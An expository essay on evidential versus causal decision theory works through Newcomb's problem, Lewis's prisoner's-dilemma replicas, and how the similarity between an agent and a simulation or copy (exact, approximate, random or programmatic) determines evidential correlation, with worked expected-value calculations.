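# Simulations, Predictable Choices and Evidential Decision Theory

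## Evidential decision theory and prediction by simulation

According to evidential decision theory (EDT), a rational agent should choose the act whose performance would be the best news about the outcome. Under its main rival, causal decision theory (CDT), the agent should choose the act with the best expected effects and ignore anything the act merely indicates. The two theories usually agree, because acts that indicate a good outcome mostly help cause it. They can disagree when an act is evidence of something it does not cause.

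The best-known case involves prediction. Suppose somebody has already predicted what you will choose, and your prize depends on the prediction. Your choice can't change the prediction, but it may be evidence about it. If the predictor ran a simulation of you, what you do is evidence of what the simulation did, and EDT takes that evidence into account. The strength of this evidence depends on how you decide and on how closely the simulation matches you.

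### Two ways to value an act

Both theories score an act by averaging over the ways the world might be, its possible states. Write *u* for the utility of an outcome, a number for how much the agent wants it. EDT then gives an act *A* the value

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A & S)

where the sum runs over the states *S*, and P(S | A) is the agent's probability for the state given that it performs the act. That conditional probability is P(S & A) divided by P(A), so it exists only if the agent has not ruled the act out completely.

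The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who is 90% confident of passing an exam if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Passing is worth 1 to her if she studied and 5 if she had fun instead, while failing is worth −8 if she studied and −2 if she had fun. Studying scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying scores 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study. If she had used the same probability of passing for both options, not studying would have scored higher, whatever that probability was.

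CDT agrees about the student, since studying really does cause passing. It objects to the conditional probability in other cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias: one toss that lands heads is evidence that the next will too, though it has no influence on the next. To keep that sort of evidence out, the version of CDT that the philosopher David Lewis published in 1981 averages over hypotheses *H* about what does and does not causally depend on the agent's acts:

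U(A) = Σ P(H) × u(H & A)

The weights P(*H*) are the same for every act, so even if learning that you are about to do *A* is very good news about which *H* is true, it does not raise the score of *A* in this formula.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case, which Nozick (1969) published in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. You face a transparent box that holds K = $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either M = $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A Predictor has already examined you and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that you would one-box.

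| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If utility is proportional to money and q is your probability that the million is there, then under CDT one-boxing is worth q × M and two-boxing is worth q × M + K. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of q.

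EDT needs to know how good the Predictor is. Let R, its accuracy, be the probability that the prediction matches the choice, and let R be the same for people who take one box and people who take both. Then

V(one box) = R × M

V(both boxes) = (1 − R) × (M + K) + R × K = (1 − R) × M + K

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, sets R = 0.9. One-boxing is then worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. For the point at which the verdict flips, put R × M > (1 − R) × M + K and solve:

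R > 1/2 + K/(2M) = 0.5005

That is barely better than chance. Nozick presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everybody would take both boxes, but Neal suspects that many people would take one. For EDT, 0.6 is well above the threshold: one-boxing has an expected value of $600,000 and two-boxing $401,000. The threshold is low because one prize is so much larger than the other. If the smaller prize were $100,000, R would have to exceed 0.55.

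### The difference Δ

EDT compares two conditional probabilities, and the gap between them is what matters. Accuracy, the usual measure of a Predictor, is therefore slightly awkward for this purpose.

Let the Predictor work by simulation: it runs some version of your decision procedure (whatever process turns your situation into a choice) and fills the opaque box if and only if the simulation one-boxes. Define

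Δ = P(simulation one-boxes | you one-box) − P(simulation one-boxes | you two-box)

Call the two probabilities a and b. One-boxing is worth a × M, and two-boxing is worth b × M + K. Subtract, and

V(one box) − V(both boxes) = M × Δ − K

So EDT favours one-boxing exactly when M × Δ exceeds K. With the usual prizes, Δ must exceed 0.001, which means the probability that the simulation one-boxed must be more than a tenth of a percentage point higher if you one-box than if you two-box. If the accuracy is R for both choices, then a = R and b = 1 − R, so Δ = 2R − 1.

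| R | Δ | V(one box) | V(both boxes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | 0.001 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | $950,000 | $51,000 |

Δ can also be calculated for Predictors who are better at spotting one kind of chooser than the other. Neal imagines one who is right about only 20% of one-boxers but about 90% of two-boxers. Here a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, so Δ = 0.1, and EDT values one-boxing at $200,000 and two-boxing at $101,000. One-boxing means giving up $1,000 for a box that is probably empty. Neal reasonably wonders whether professed followers of EDT would really do that, but EDT requires it, because their chance of getting a million is twice as high if they one-box.

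A Predictor's overall hit rate, on the other hand, can be misleading. In a passage Neal quotes, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker recalled that when he first heard the problem, he saw no mystery in a Predictor who is right 90% of the time. He assumed that nearly everyone would take both boxes, so the Predictor could predict two-boxing for everyone. He later conceded that he had misjudged people. If he had been right, this Predictor would have a 90% record, but the opaque box would be empty for every participant, so a, b and Δ would all be zero. This is why R is defined using separate accuracies for one-boxers and two-boxers.

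### Recorded accuracy and the agent's own probability

Two of the conditions Neal sets for a Newcomb problem look similar but concern different people's probabilities. Under condition (i), an outside observer finds from the record of past predictions that the Predictor is right with probability R about those who take one box and also about those who take both. Condition (k) requires that, while you are deliberating, your own probability for a correct prediction, given either choice *and everything else you know*, is also R. "Everything else" includes even where you live, how you felt about your decision theory course, what you have heard about the Predictor's methods and which way you are leaning at the moment.

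Neal gives an example in which the first condition holds but the second fails. Suppose all participants leave the choice to a randomising device. Half of them set the device to one-box with probability 0.8, and the other half with probability 0.2. The Predictor knows which half each person belongs to but cannot foresee what any device will choose, so it predicts one-boxing for everyone in the 0.8 group and two-boxing for everyone in the 0.2 group. An observer who tallies the results will find that the predictions were right for 80% of the one-boxers and 80% of the two-boxers. For the observer, R is therefore 0.8 and Δ is 0.6.

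A participant who knows this set-up and knows that she has set her own device to 0.8 can work out that the million is in the box. It is there whichever choice the device produces, so her Δ is zero. With the observer's figures, EDT would value one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000. With her own figures, the values are $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes.

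EDT should use her figures, because it evaluates an act by the news the act would bring *to the agent who performs it*, and that depends on what she already knows. The observer's 0.8 is for a participant drawn at random from the records, whereas she has information about herself that accounts for the whole pattern in the records. Neal traces a similar distinction to the philosopher Ellery Eells, who separated beliefs about a randomly selected participant from beliefs about the particular person deciding. Where condition (k) holds, the agent may read R off the record and put it into the formula, as the textbook calculation does, usually without comment.

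An agent can more easily be sure that (k) holds if the Predictor has a very good record. If the Predictor is right about 90% of people, you might well suspect that something unusual about you puts you among the other 10%. If it is right about 99.99%, it is much harder to believe that you are one of the exceptions. But a high R isn't enough. The agent also needs some idea of *why* the predictions are right, and whether its own choice would still give it new information once it knows that reason.

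### Lewis on replicas

The Predictor may be accurate because it has a copy of the agent, or something close to a copy. Lewis (1979) made this idea prominent in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, although his main aim was to show that the two puzzles in the title are the same.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two people who cannot communicate must each decide whether to cooperate. Each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if neither cooperates than if both do. Lewis describes a version with the payoffs from Newcomb's problem. Each prisoner may take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives $1 million if and only if the *other* prisoner leaves the $1,000. Each can therefore take $1,000, but nothing he does now can affect whether he also receives the million. The same is true in Newcomb's problem. The only apparent difference is that the million depends on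 a prediction about you in Newcomb's problem and on what your partner does in the dilemma.

Lewis closes the gap by asking which features of the "prediction" matter. It can come before, during or after the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it. No one has to form a belief about what you will do, since a machine could move the money. The problem only requires that whether you get the million depends on some process whose result *could* justify a prediction about you. Lewis writes that the potentially predictive process "par excellence" is simulation, which means making a replica of you, putting it in a replica of your predicament, and seeing whether it takes the thousand.

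He allows many things to serve as a replica. An atom-for-atom duplicate would do, and so might a working scale model, a pattern of bits in a computer, beads on an abacus or marks on paper. Another person in the same predicament, such as your fellow prisoner, would be a less exact replica but would also do. The prisoner's dilemma is therefore a Newcomb problem in which someone rather like you does the predicting.

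Even a very poor replica can bring EDT and CDT into full conflict. Lewis defines "average estimated reliability" as the mean of the agent's conditional probabilities that the process predicts correctly given that the agent takes the thousand, and given that the agent declines it. EDT and CDT disagree whenever this average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger, K/M. For these prizes the threshold is 0.5005, so the agent need only expect the process to do "little better than chance". The condition is equivalent to Δ > K/M, since the average always equals (1 + Δ)/2.

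Lewis also notes when there is no conflict. Your partner may be too unlike you, you may both be apt to choose at random, or the smaller prize may be too large relative to the larger one. The last possibility deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the threshold of 0.5005 applies only to one particular set of prizes. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* presents a dilemma with prison terms instead. If both prisoners confess, each serves five years; if both stay silent, each serves one; if only one confesses, he goes free and the silent one serves eight. With a partner who is 80% likely to choose as you do, you can expect 2.4 years in prison if you stay silent and 4 if you confess, so EDT favours silence. It does so only while that probability is above two thirds, where Δ is about 0.33, so a replica that is only slightly better than chance would not be enough.

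Lewis would take the thousand however reliable the replica, because he thinks he gets his million or fails to get it regardless. Whether he is right is a separate question from how strong the correlation is. Others have questioned his claim that the two puzzles are the same. *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem* (Badici, 2023) describes an objection based on differences in what the agents know in the two cases. *There are replicas and replicas* (Céspedes, 2013) defends Lewis against a challenge from the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez. Bermúdez later argued that in a strategic choice, by definition, neither player knows anything about the other's choice. Neal treats this argument as a quarrel over terminology and replies that it does not settle what the two prisoners should do.

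Neal sees one real difference, which is that your fellow prisoner does not predict you individually. If she resembles you because you are both embezzlers of a certain type, she simulates any other embezzler of that type just as well. He still agrees that EDT and CDT conflict in the dilemma. The size of Δ depends on which of the influences on your choice the replica shares, not on whether anybody built it with you in mind.

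### Copies, approximations and partial models

Lewis's list of replicas groups together things that differ considerably in this respect. An *exact copy* is a second instance of your decision procedure, given the same complete input. An atom-for-atom duplicate of you is one, provided that its predicament is also a duplicate of yours. An *approximate simulation* also runs your procedure, but with errors, perhaps because the Predictor could not measure your brain perfectly or had to simplify the room you are in. A *partial model* represents only some of what influences your choice, and it may run nothing that resembles your thinking. A table showing how often people with your education and place of birth take one box would count. The fellow prisoner also fits best here because, although she is a complete decision-maker, she shares only some of the influences on your choice.

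Δ doesn't depend only on fidelity, so it need not fall steadily from the exact copy down to the table. The Predictor in Neal's example with the randomising devices knows exactly how each participant has set the device, yet Δ is zero for a participant who knows her own setting. Stalnaker's imagined Predictor is right nine times out of ten without consulting a model of anybody, and Δ is again zero. But a mediocre replica that matches you 60% of the time, whichever way you choose, has a Δ of 0.2, which is two hundred times what EDT needs.

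So the features that make a choice easy to predict may not be the ones that make it informative. An agent's procedure may be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same complete input and internal state. Its output may be easy to predict without running it. The procedure may involve chance, or it may belong to a person whom no available model fully captures. Which of these features make Δ large, and which only make the Predictor appear accurate?

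## Deterministic procedures and exact copies

Your procedure being deterministic does not by itself imply anything about anyone else's choice. But if you have an exact copy, it must choose as you do, so Δ is as large as it can be.

### Twins at two whiteboards

Suppose you are a deterministic computer program that wants money only for itself. Somebody makes a perfect copy of you and runs it light-years away. You and the copy are in identical simulated rooms, each with a whiteboard and markers. You can either send the copy $1,000,000 or keep $1,000 for yourself. The copy has the same options, and you will both choose long before any signal could travel between you.

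Under CDT, you should keep the $1,000. Suppose you think there is a 1% chance that the copy will send you the million. CDT treats that chance as the same whatever you do, so sending is worth $10,000 and keeping is worth $11,000. Under EDT, sending is worth $1,000,000 and keeping is worth $1,000, because you and the copy are bound to do the same thing. So if you send, you should expect to end up with $1,000,000, not $10,000. Followers of CDT can admit this, since they don't think that expectation is the right guide to action.

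The correlation between you and your copy covers far more than the two options. Whatever you write on your whiteboard, the copy writes on its own. Even if you were offered $10 million to make the boards differ, you might spin round with your eyes shut and write the first word that came to mind, but the copy would do the same and write the same word. A Predictor who relied on your sensible habits could no longer predict you once you started acting this way, whereas the copy would still match you, however silly your reasons.

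The argument that your choices must match has three premises:

1. You and the copy run the same procedure.
2. You start from the same internal state and receive the same complete input.
3. The procedure is deterministic.

You and your copy therefore give the same output, so P(copy sends | you send) = 1, P(copy sends | you keep) = 0, and Δ = 1.

That last step assumes two more things. Δ consists of your probabilities, so you must know that the three premises hold. You must also not have ruled out either act, because otherwise one of the conditional probabilities would be undefined. Critics of EDT have emphasized this second assumption. The argument doesn't depend on time or distance, so it applies equally to a Newcomb simulation that finished running yesterday. With Δ = 1 and the usual prizes, EDT values one-boxing at $999,000 more than two-boxing.

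*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) discusses two identical deterministic agents in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If p is the probability that the other agent cooperates, CDT values cooperating at 2p and defecting at 2p + 1, so it recommends defecting whatever p is. Let Δ be the probability that the other agent cooperates given that the first cooperates, minus the probability that it cooperates given that the first defects. EDT values cooperating 2Δ − 1 more than defecting, so it recommends cooperating only if Δ exceeds 0.5. Against an exact copy, Δ is 1, and EDT values cooperating at 2 and defecting at 1.

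The copy need not be perfect for EDT to recommend cooperating. Soares and Fallenstein think it prudent to cooperate with an opponent guaranteed to match your action 90% of the time. With their payoffs, EDT recommends the same, since cooperating has an expected payoff of 1.8 and defecting 1.2. If the opponent matched your action only 70% of the time, EDT would recommend defecting, with an expected payoff of 1.6 against 1.4 for cooperating.

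### Removing one premise at a time

Suppose a programmer can edit your code after it is copied but before you act, so that you and your copy may no longer run the same procedure. Soares and Fallenstein grant that CDT is right that the programmer should make you defect. A programmer who followed EDT and cared only about your winnings would do the same, because the edit doesn't change the copy's code and the programmer's decision is no evidence of what that code does.

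Accidental differences matter less often. A copying error in a memory that has no bearing on the choice leaves Δ at 1, but an error in the routine that compares the payoffs may change Δ.

You and your copy might run the same procedure on slightly different inputs. For example, you might have a blue hat and the copy a red one. Hardly any procedure would produce a different choice because of the hat.

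If there is a pair of dice in your room and none in the copy's, you can win the $10 million by rolling them and writing down the total. Δ for the original choice depends on how you use the dice. If you and the copy would both ignore them, Δ is still 1. If you resolve to send the money on an even total and keep it on an odd one, your choice depends on something the copy doesn't have, so Δ is zero once you have made that resolution. Dice in *both* simulated rooms wouldn't help, because identical deterministic simulations would produce identical rolls.

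The input also includes what you know. Suppose a light comes on in your room to show that the copy has already chosen, but the copy saw no such light when it chose. This difference is more likely to matter than a hat. Some agents who would otherwise send the money might see the light, reason that the copy's choice is already made, and keep the $1,000. Whether sending after seeing the light is still evidence that the copy sent without seeing it depends on how the procedure treats that sort of information. A Predictor who wants an exact copy of a participant in Newcomb's problem must therefore tell the simulation that the boxes have already been filled or left empty, although this hasn't happened yet.

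Suppose a truthful sign in your room reads "Your copy has sent the million." You can still keep your $1,000 without contradiction, because the copy saw no sign. If instead the copy saw a truthful sign about you with the same wording, then either you will send the money or some part of the scenario is false.

If each instance makes its own independent random draws, the link between the instances weakens, and if each tosses a fair coin, the link disappears. But premise 3 can hold even if physics is not deterministic. Two working calculators of the same model will give the same answer to the same sum, despite any quantum randomness in their components, because their makers designed them so that this randomness hardly ever affects the result.

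An occasional fault reduces Δ only slightly. Suppose each program independently has a 1% chance of a fault that reverses its output, and you initially consider sending and keeping equally likely. The outputs match if both programs have a fault or neither does, which has a probability of 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802. Δ is then 2 × 0.9802 − 1, or about 0.96.

### Deterministic but hard to predict

A deterministic agent can be hard to predict. In Neal's example, a participant in Newcomb's problem decides to take one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. She is unlikely to know whether the sum is even until she works it out, so from her point of view the choice is effectively random. If her number is 555-0142, the digits add up to 22, and she would take one box every time she followed this rule.

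A Predictor who simulates her thoughts in detail, including her memory of the number, will get the same total, so Δ = 1. A coarser model might include her age, her education and even the fact that she is using this rule, but without the number its predictions would be no better than chance, so Δ = 0. Yet a Predictor who knew her rule and had a phone book could get the answer right without simulating her. Whether a procedure is deterministic doesn't depend on what the Predictor knows, but how hard the resulting choice is to predict does.

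The example also shows that a simulation can be accurate in almost every respect and still choose differently from her. Suppose its only error is a 5 where her number has a 4. Its total is 23, so it takes both boxes. If she knew that one of the simulation's digits was off by one, she would know that its choice must be the opposite of hers, and Δ would be −1. EDT would then recommend taking both boxes, since she would get $1,001,000 by taking both and nothing by taking one. If she knew only that one digit had been replaced at random, with odd and even equally likely, her choice would give her no evidence about the simulation's choice.

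Random choices, for their part, can be easy to predict. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to take the worse of its options and takes the better one only if cosmic rays hit it. Anybody can predict this agent with great success by assuming that there will be no cosmic rays. So all four combinations are possible:

| | Easy to predict | Hard to predict |
|---|---|---|
| **Deterministic** | A program whose only instruction is to take one box | Someone who decides by the digits of her phone number, if the Predictor doesn't know the number |
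| **Random** | An agent that takes the worse option unless a cosmic ray hits it | Someone who tosses a fair coin |

For an exact copy, the rows matter more than the columns. The copy always makes the same choice as the phone-number chooser, while the coarse model predicts that choice no better than chance. In the cosmic-ray case, both the coarse model and the copy are nearly always right, but a ray that hits you won't also hit the copy. If you find yourself taking the better option, that is evidence that a ray hit you, and the copy has probably still taken the worse option. Δ is therefore close to zero despite the predictions' excellent record.

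Whatever the physical limits on copying people, programs can be copied exactly. Neal points out that a standard digital computer is designed so that its state can be duplicated, despite the quantum aspects of the hardware. If a digital participant also deliberates in an artificial environment, with no video feed from outside, the Predictor can run the duplicate in the same environment on a faster computer and have a perfect prediction before the participant "enters" the deliberation room.

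Neal finds this problem interesting but insists that it isn't the standard one, which is about how *humans* should decide. He doubts that the right answer for an AI must also be right for a person, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs of a conscious program would be two conscious beings or one. He also wonders whether it would matter if some colours in one environment were very slightly off, giving the two runs a tiny chance of diverging. A chance that small would change Δ, at least, only slightly.

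### Programs that resemble each other

Most pairs of programs are not exact copies. Two programs can look quite different and still compute the same function, as when one multiplies and the other adds repeatedly. They can also differ by a single character and do opposite things. You need to know whether they do the same thing *with this input*.

Let s be your credence (your degree of belief, as a probability) that the other program computes the same function as yours on the input you have both received. If it does, your outputs are the same. If it doesn't, assume that they are independent. Assume too that both programs have the same base rate of sending the money, g, whether or not they compute the same function. Your own choice then gives you no hint about whether they do, so s stays the same whichever act you condition on. This gives

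P(other sends | you send) = s + (1 − s) × g

P(other sends | you keep) = (1 − s) × g

Subtract the second line from the first and the base rate cancels, leaving

Δ = s

When s = 0.3 and g = 0.5, the other program sends with probability 0.65 if you send and 0.35 if you keep. With the whiteboard example's payoffs, EDT values sending at $650,000 and keeping at $351,000. Lowering g to 0.2 reduces the probabilities to 0.44 and 0.14, so both acts are worth less, but Δ remains 0.3 and sending is still worth $299,000 more than keeping.

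The probability that the outputs match differs from s because it includes cases where the programs compute different functions but agree by luck. In the example with g = 0.5, the outputs match 65% of the time. The programs compute the same function in 30% of all cases and agree by luck in another 35%. According to EDT, only the 30% gives you a reason to send the money.

For the whiteboard payoffs, a credence of 0.3 is three hundred times the minimum required under EDT. It is too low in the prisoner's dilemma that Soares and Fallenstein use, where Δ has to exceed 0.5 for EDT to recommend cooperating. At 0.3, cooperating is worth 1.3 and defecting is worth 1.7.

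The assumption about base rates can fail. Suppose programs that compute the same function as yours are mostly of a cautious type that sends only 10% of the time, whereas if the two programs differ, each sends half the time. Sending is then some evidence that the two programs compute different functions. If s is initially 0.3, your credence that the functions are the same falls to about 0.08 if you send and rises to about 0.44 if you keep. Δ is about 0.26 rather than 0.3.

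Something similar may happen to an agent that sends the money only because of elaborate reasoning about EDT and copies. The more its choice depends on such reasoning, the less evidence the choice provides about programs that reason in more ordinary ways.

### Paying to find out how alike you are

If so much depends on s, an agent might want to investigate it, and Finnveden works out when it should in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* He uses d for the quantity called Δ here. He sets aside cases in which one agent observes or predicts the other, so the agents' choices are correlated only because they might be running similar algorithms. For example, Alice may be confident about which algorithms make choices correlated with hers and which don't, but unsure which kind Bob runs.

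In his symmetrical case, Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3. Sending is worthwhile if 3Δ exceeds 1. Each can also press a button that reveals a relevant fact about their algorithms. One answer would raise Δ to 0.5 and the other would lower it to 0.1. Suppose the answers are equally likely, so that Δ starts at 0.3. Sending without looking is then worth 3 × 0.3 − 1, a loss of 10 cents compared with doing nothing. Pressing the button and sending only after the favourable answer is worth 0.5 × (3 × 0.5 − 1), a gain of 25 cents. So an EDT agent should press the button if it costs less than 25 cents.

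If the possible answers were 0.5 and 0.4, Alice would send the money either way and shouldn't pay anything to find out. Evidence usually works this way, which Finnveden finds somewhat reassuring. It also means that evidence about similarity is worth little when the prizes are very unequal. The whiteboard payoffs put a million dollars at stake, but with s = 0.3, learning for certain whether the programs compute the same function would have a 70% chance of saving you $1,000, so it's worth at most $700.

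He is less comfortable with the asymmetrical cases. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice's choice is evidence only about Bob's, with Δ = 0.5, Bob's only about Carol's, and Carol's only about Alice's. If Alice sends money to Bob, that is evidence that Bob will send money to Carol, which doesn't benefit Alice. If she sends it to Carol, that is evidence that Bob will send money to Alice, so her expected net gain is 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Under EDT, Alice should therefore help Carol, the agent whose choice is evidence about hers.

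Now suppose that each of these correlations is equally likely to be perfect or non-existent, and that Alice can check any one of them for 10 cents. If she checks whether her own choice is evidence about Bob's and sends money only when it is, Bob will tend to adopt the matching policy and send money only when his choice is evidence about Carol's. That halves what Alice can expect from him, so her policy is worth only 15 cents.

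Alice does much better if she checks whether Carol's choice is evidence about hers. Bob's matching policy is to send money only when Alice's choice is evidence about his, and those are the only cases in which she could have hoped to get anything from him. This policy is worth 90 cents. Finnveden calls the result "quite wild" and says he is still puzzled by it.

An agent should leave its own choice out of the evidence it uses to estimate these correlations. Given that Alice sent the money, the probability that she sent it is 1 whatever Carol does, so evidence of Alice's choice always reduces Δ to zero. Under Finnveden's assumptions, evidence that does not come from her choice may raise or lower Δ but leaves it the same on average, just as 0.5 and 0.1 average 0.3.

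### Conditioning on an act you will not perform

A deterministic agent's procedure will produce only one act. If the agent knew enough about itself, it would know which, and would give the other act a probability of zero. EDT would then have to divide by zero to evaluate the other act. Soares and Fallenstein, who raise this objection, accept that introducing some uncertainty about what the agent will do partly avoids the problem, but they find that unsatisfactory.

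A related objection is logical. Suppose both whiteboard twins kept their $1,000, and you tell one of them afterwards that if it had sent the million, its copy would have done so too, and it would now be rich. Given its code and its input, it was always going to keep the $1,000. Supposing that the same code sent the million on the same input is therefore a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. You could also prove that if it had sent the million, its copy would have kept the $1,000 and it would now have nothing. EDT's defenders say that only the two matching outcomes were ever possible, but on this view the only possible outcome was that both twins kept their $1,000.

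The natural reply is that EDT uses the agent's probabilities while it is still deciding, and at that point it doesn't know its output. Compare a sum. Before you multiply 127 by 349, you can reasonably give some probability to the middle digit of the answer being a 3 and some to its being another digit, although only one of these is mathematically possible. If two calculators are about to do this sum, you can also be sure that they will agree. The probability that the second shows a 3 in the middle, given that the first does, is 1, and the probability that it shows anything else there is 0. These can't both be 1, so the trick of proving whatever you like from a contradiction has no counterpart here. (The answer is 44,323.)

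A deliberating program is in much the same position. It learns what its code outputs by running the code, which it does by deciding. Until it finishes, both acts can have positive probability, so Δ = 1 makes sense.

I say "can" because the uncertainty has to be of the right kind. Soares and Fallenstein's point about this is stronger than their point about dividing by zero. Their agent, which cosmic rays might hit, gives both acts a positive probability. But if it takes the better option, it has probably been hit, and it would pay a significant sum to have itself reset. EDT may therefore judge the better option to be worse because of a fault that would explain the act but doesn't affect its merits.

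The example of the faulty twins also shows this numerically. When sending and keeping seemed equally likely and each program had a 1% chance of a fault, Δ was about 0.96. Now suppose you are 99.9% sure that your shared code says to keep the money. If you then send it, by far the most likely explanation is a fault in your own machine, and your copy's machine is probably fine. The probability that the copy sends is about 0.10 if you send and 0.01 if you keep, so Δ is only about 0.09. As you approach certainty about what the code says, Δ falls to zero. An agent that starts out sure that it will keep the money can therefore lose its evidential reason to send it, even though its copy is as exact as before.

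So the correlation survives uncertainty about what the shared procedure will output, but not uncertainty about a private fault. Whether this answers the objection depends on what you want from a decision theory. Soares and Fallenstein want a formal procedure that takes a full description of an environment and an agent within it and identifies the agent's best available action. A full description settles what a deterministic agent will do, so they need another way to make sense of the alternatives. Functional decision theory needs one too, because it asks what would follow if the procedure had a different output. An agent that has to decide before it has worked out its own output doesn't face the problem in that form, but it does need probabilities for unfinished computations. Standard probability theory doesn't supply them, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1. Finnveden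 warns that uncertainty about such computations, or "logical uncertainty", causes all kinds of problems for Bayesian methods.

### Correlations with nothing to check them against

For an exact copy, the three premises determine Δ, so anyone who accepts them and sets Δ at 0.5 has made a mistake. It is much less clear where such probabilities would come from when the programs are merely similar, or what would count as a mistake in assigning them.

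Suppose Alice has Bob's source code but can't work out what it will do in the time she has. She notices that its structure resembles hers and that the same training method produced them both, so she concludes that they will probably act alike. She bases this judgement on rules of thumb learned from seeing how other programs behaved. Her two conditional probabilities can be treated as bets, one on what Bob does if she sends the money and the other on what he does if she keeps it. If she keeps it, Bob's action settles the second bet, but the first is called off, and she never learns whether that estimate was accurate.

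Δ is the difference between the two, so Alice could have an excellent record on every prediction that is ever tested and still have a poor value for Δ, if a value for Δ can be poor at all. Another agent could agree with her about every mathematical fact that either of them can check and still disagree about what her sending the money would indicate.

Such disagreements could leave both parties worse off. Suppose Alice considers binding herself to cooperate but decides against it because she estimates that Bob's program would exploit her. Bob has considered the same possibility and estimated that he would have cooperated in return. Since Alice never binds herself, neither estimate is tested, and they can keep missing the same opportunity indefinitely. Talking may not help, because if Alice announces that she will cooperate provided Bob says "yes", Bob learns only that her program outputs that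 sentence. He must still rely on his own rules of thumb to judge what it will do if he says "yes".

One suggested remedy is for agents to try the other act at random now and then, so that both bets are sometimes settled. Some of these random acts will be bad and might disrupt cooperation that was going well. The remedy also has a more basic flaw for the correlations at issue here. If Alice sends the money because of a private random number, her act is no longer the output of the computation she might share with Bob. She learns how often Bob sends when she acts at random, not how often he sends when her act comes from that computation. An exact copy with the same random numbers would experiment at the same moments, but Alice doesn't need the experiment in that case.

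A better test is to look at how the two programs have behaved on other inputs. Suppose both have faced a thousand comparable choices. Bob's program sent the money in 325 of the 500 cases where Alice's sent it, and in 175 of the 500 where hers kept it. That gives Δ = 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3, and we don't have to imagine either program doing something it didn't do. The result still depends on which past choices count as comparable. That may be obvious for a routine choice, but for a choice unlike any the programs have faced before, Alice and Bob could reasonably count different cases and get different values of Δ.

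## Random choices and repeated simulations

If you and an exact copy of you each decide by tossing your own coin, you won't always make the same choice. Your choice may still be evidence about the copy's, because you share a disposition. Let p be this disposition, the probability that your procedure yields one-boxing in this situation. You may not know what p is. In that case, taking one box makes high values of p more credible, so you should also think it more likely that the copy took one box.

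People can't estimate p well by introspection. Someone who buys coffee on some mornings and tea on others may not know whether she picks coffee 40% or 60% of the time, so each coffee she buys should raise her estimate a little. How much her choice reveals about a copy's choice depends on how uncertain she is about p.

### A shared disposition with separate draws

Let m be the mean of p, averaged over all the values you think possible. It is also your probability that you will take one box. Assume that, for any particular value of p, your draw and the simulation's draw are independent. The probability that you both one-box is then p² for that value, and E[p²] once you average over your uncertainty. Dividing by the probability that you one-box gives

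P(simulation one-boxes | you one-box) = E[p²] / m

The probability that you two-box while the simulation one-boxes is E[p(1 − p)], which equals m − E[p²]. You two-box with probability 1 − m, so

P(simulation one-boxes | you two-box) = (m − E[p²]) / (1 − m)

Subtract the second from the first, over the common denominator m(1 − m), and two of the terms cancel. What remains is

Δ = (E[p²] − m²) / (m(1 − m)) = Var(p) / (m(1 − m))

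because E[p²] − m² is the variance of p, the standard measure of how widely its possible values are spread.

The formula gives the expected result in two extreme cases. If p can only be 0 or 1, as with a deterministic exact copy, then p² = p, the variance is m(1 − m), and Δ = 1. If you know p, whether it is 0.5 or 0.99, the variance and Δ are both zero. In all other cases, Δ is between 0 and 1. Since Δ is never negative here, a shared disposition with separate draws never makes your choice evidence that the simulation did the opposite.

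The denominator has a meaning of its own. Count your choice as 1 if you take one box and 0 if you take both, and m(1 − m) is the variance of that number. Part of this variance comes from your not knowing p, and that part is Var(p). The rest, E[p(1 − p)], is the luck of the draw, which would remain even if you knew p exactly. Δ is the fraction that comes from not knowing p. (For people, one could try to estimate this fraction by asking the same person twice.)

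The twins with faulty machines are a special case. Their shared disposition to send the money is either 0.99 or 0.01. If you think these values are equally likely, the variance is 0.49² = 0.2401, and dividing by 0.25 gives the same 0.96 as before. If you are 99.9% sure that the disposition is 0.01, the formula gives 0.09, also as before.

A rare act can sometimes be more informative. Suppose 1% of procedures always one-box and the other 99% do so only one time in a thousand. You are almost certain you will take both boxes. But if you take one, you very probably have one of the rare procedures, and a simulation of you has a 91% chance of taking one box too. If you take both, the chance that the simulation takes one is about 0.1%. Δ is therefore 0.91, although the variance of p is less than 0.01.

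A calculation in Neal's discussion of the prisoner's dilemma can serve as a check on the formula. Alice and Sue are embezzlers from the same population, in which some unknown fraction would cooperate. Neal represents Alice's uncertainty about that fraction by a Beta(a, a) distribution, which is roughly what she would believe after seeing 2a embezzlers choose, half of them each way. If Alice cooperates, her probability that Sue cooperates rises from 1/2 by 1/(4a + 2), and if she defects, it falls by the same amount. Δ is the difference between the two resulting probabilities, 1/(2a + 1). The formula divides the variance of the distribution, 1/(4(2a + 1)), by m(1 − m) = 1/4, which gives the same answer.

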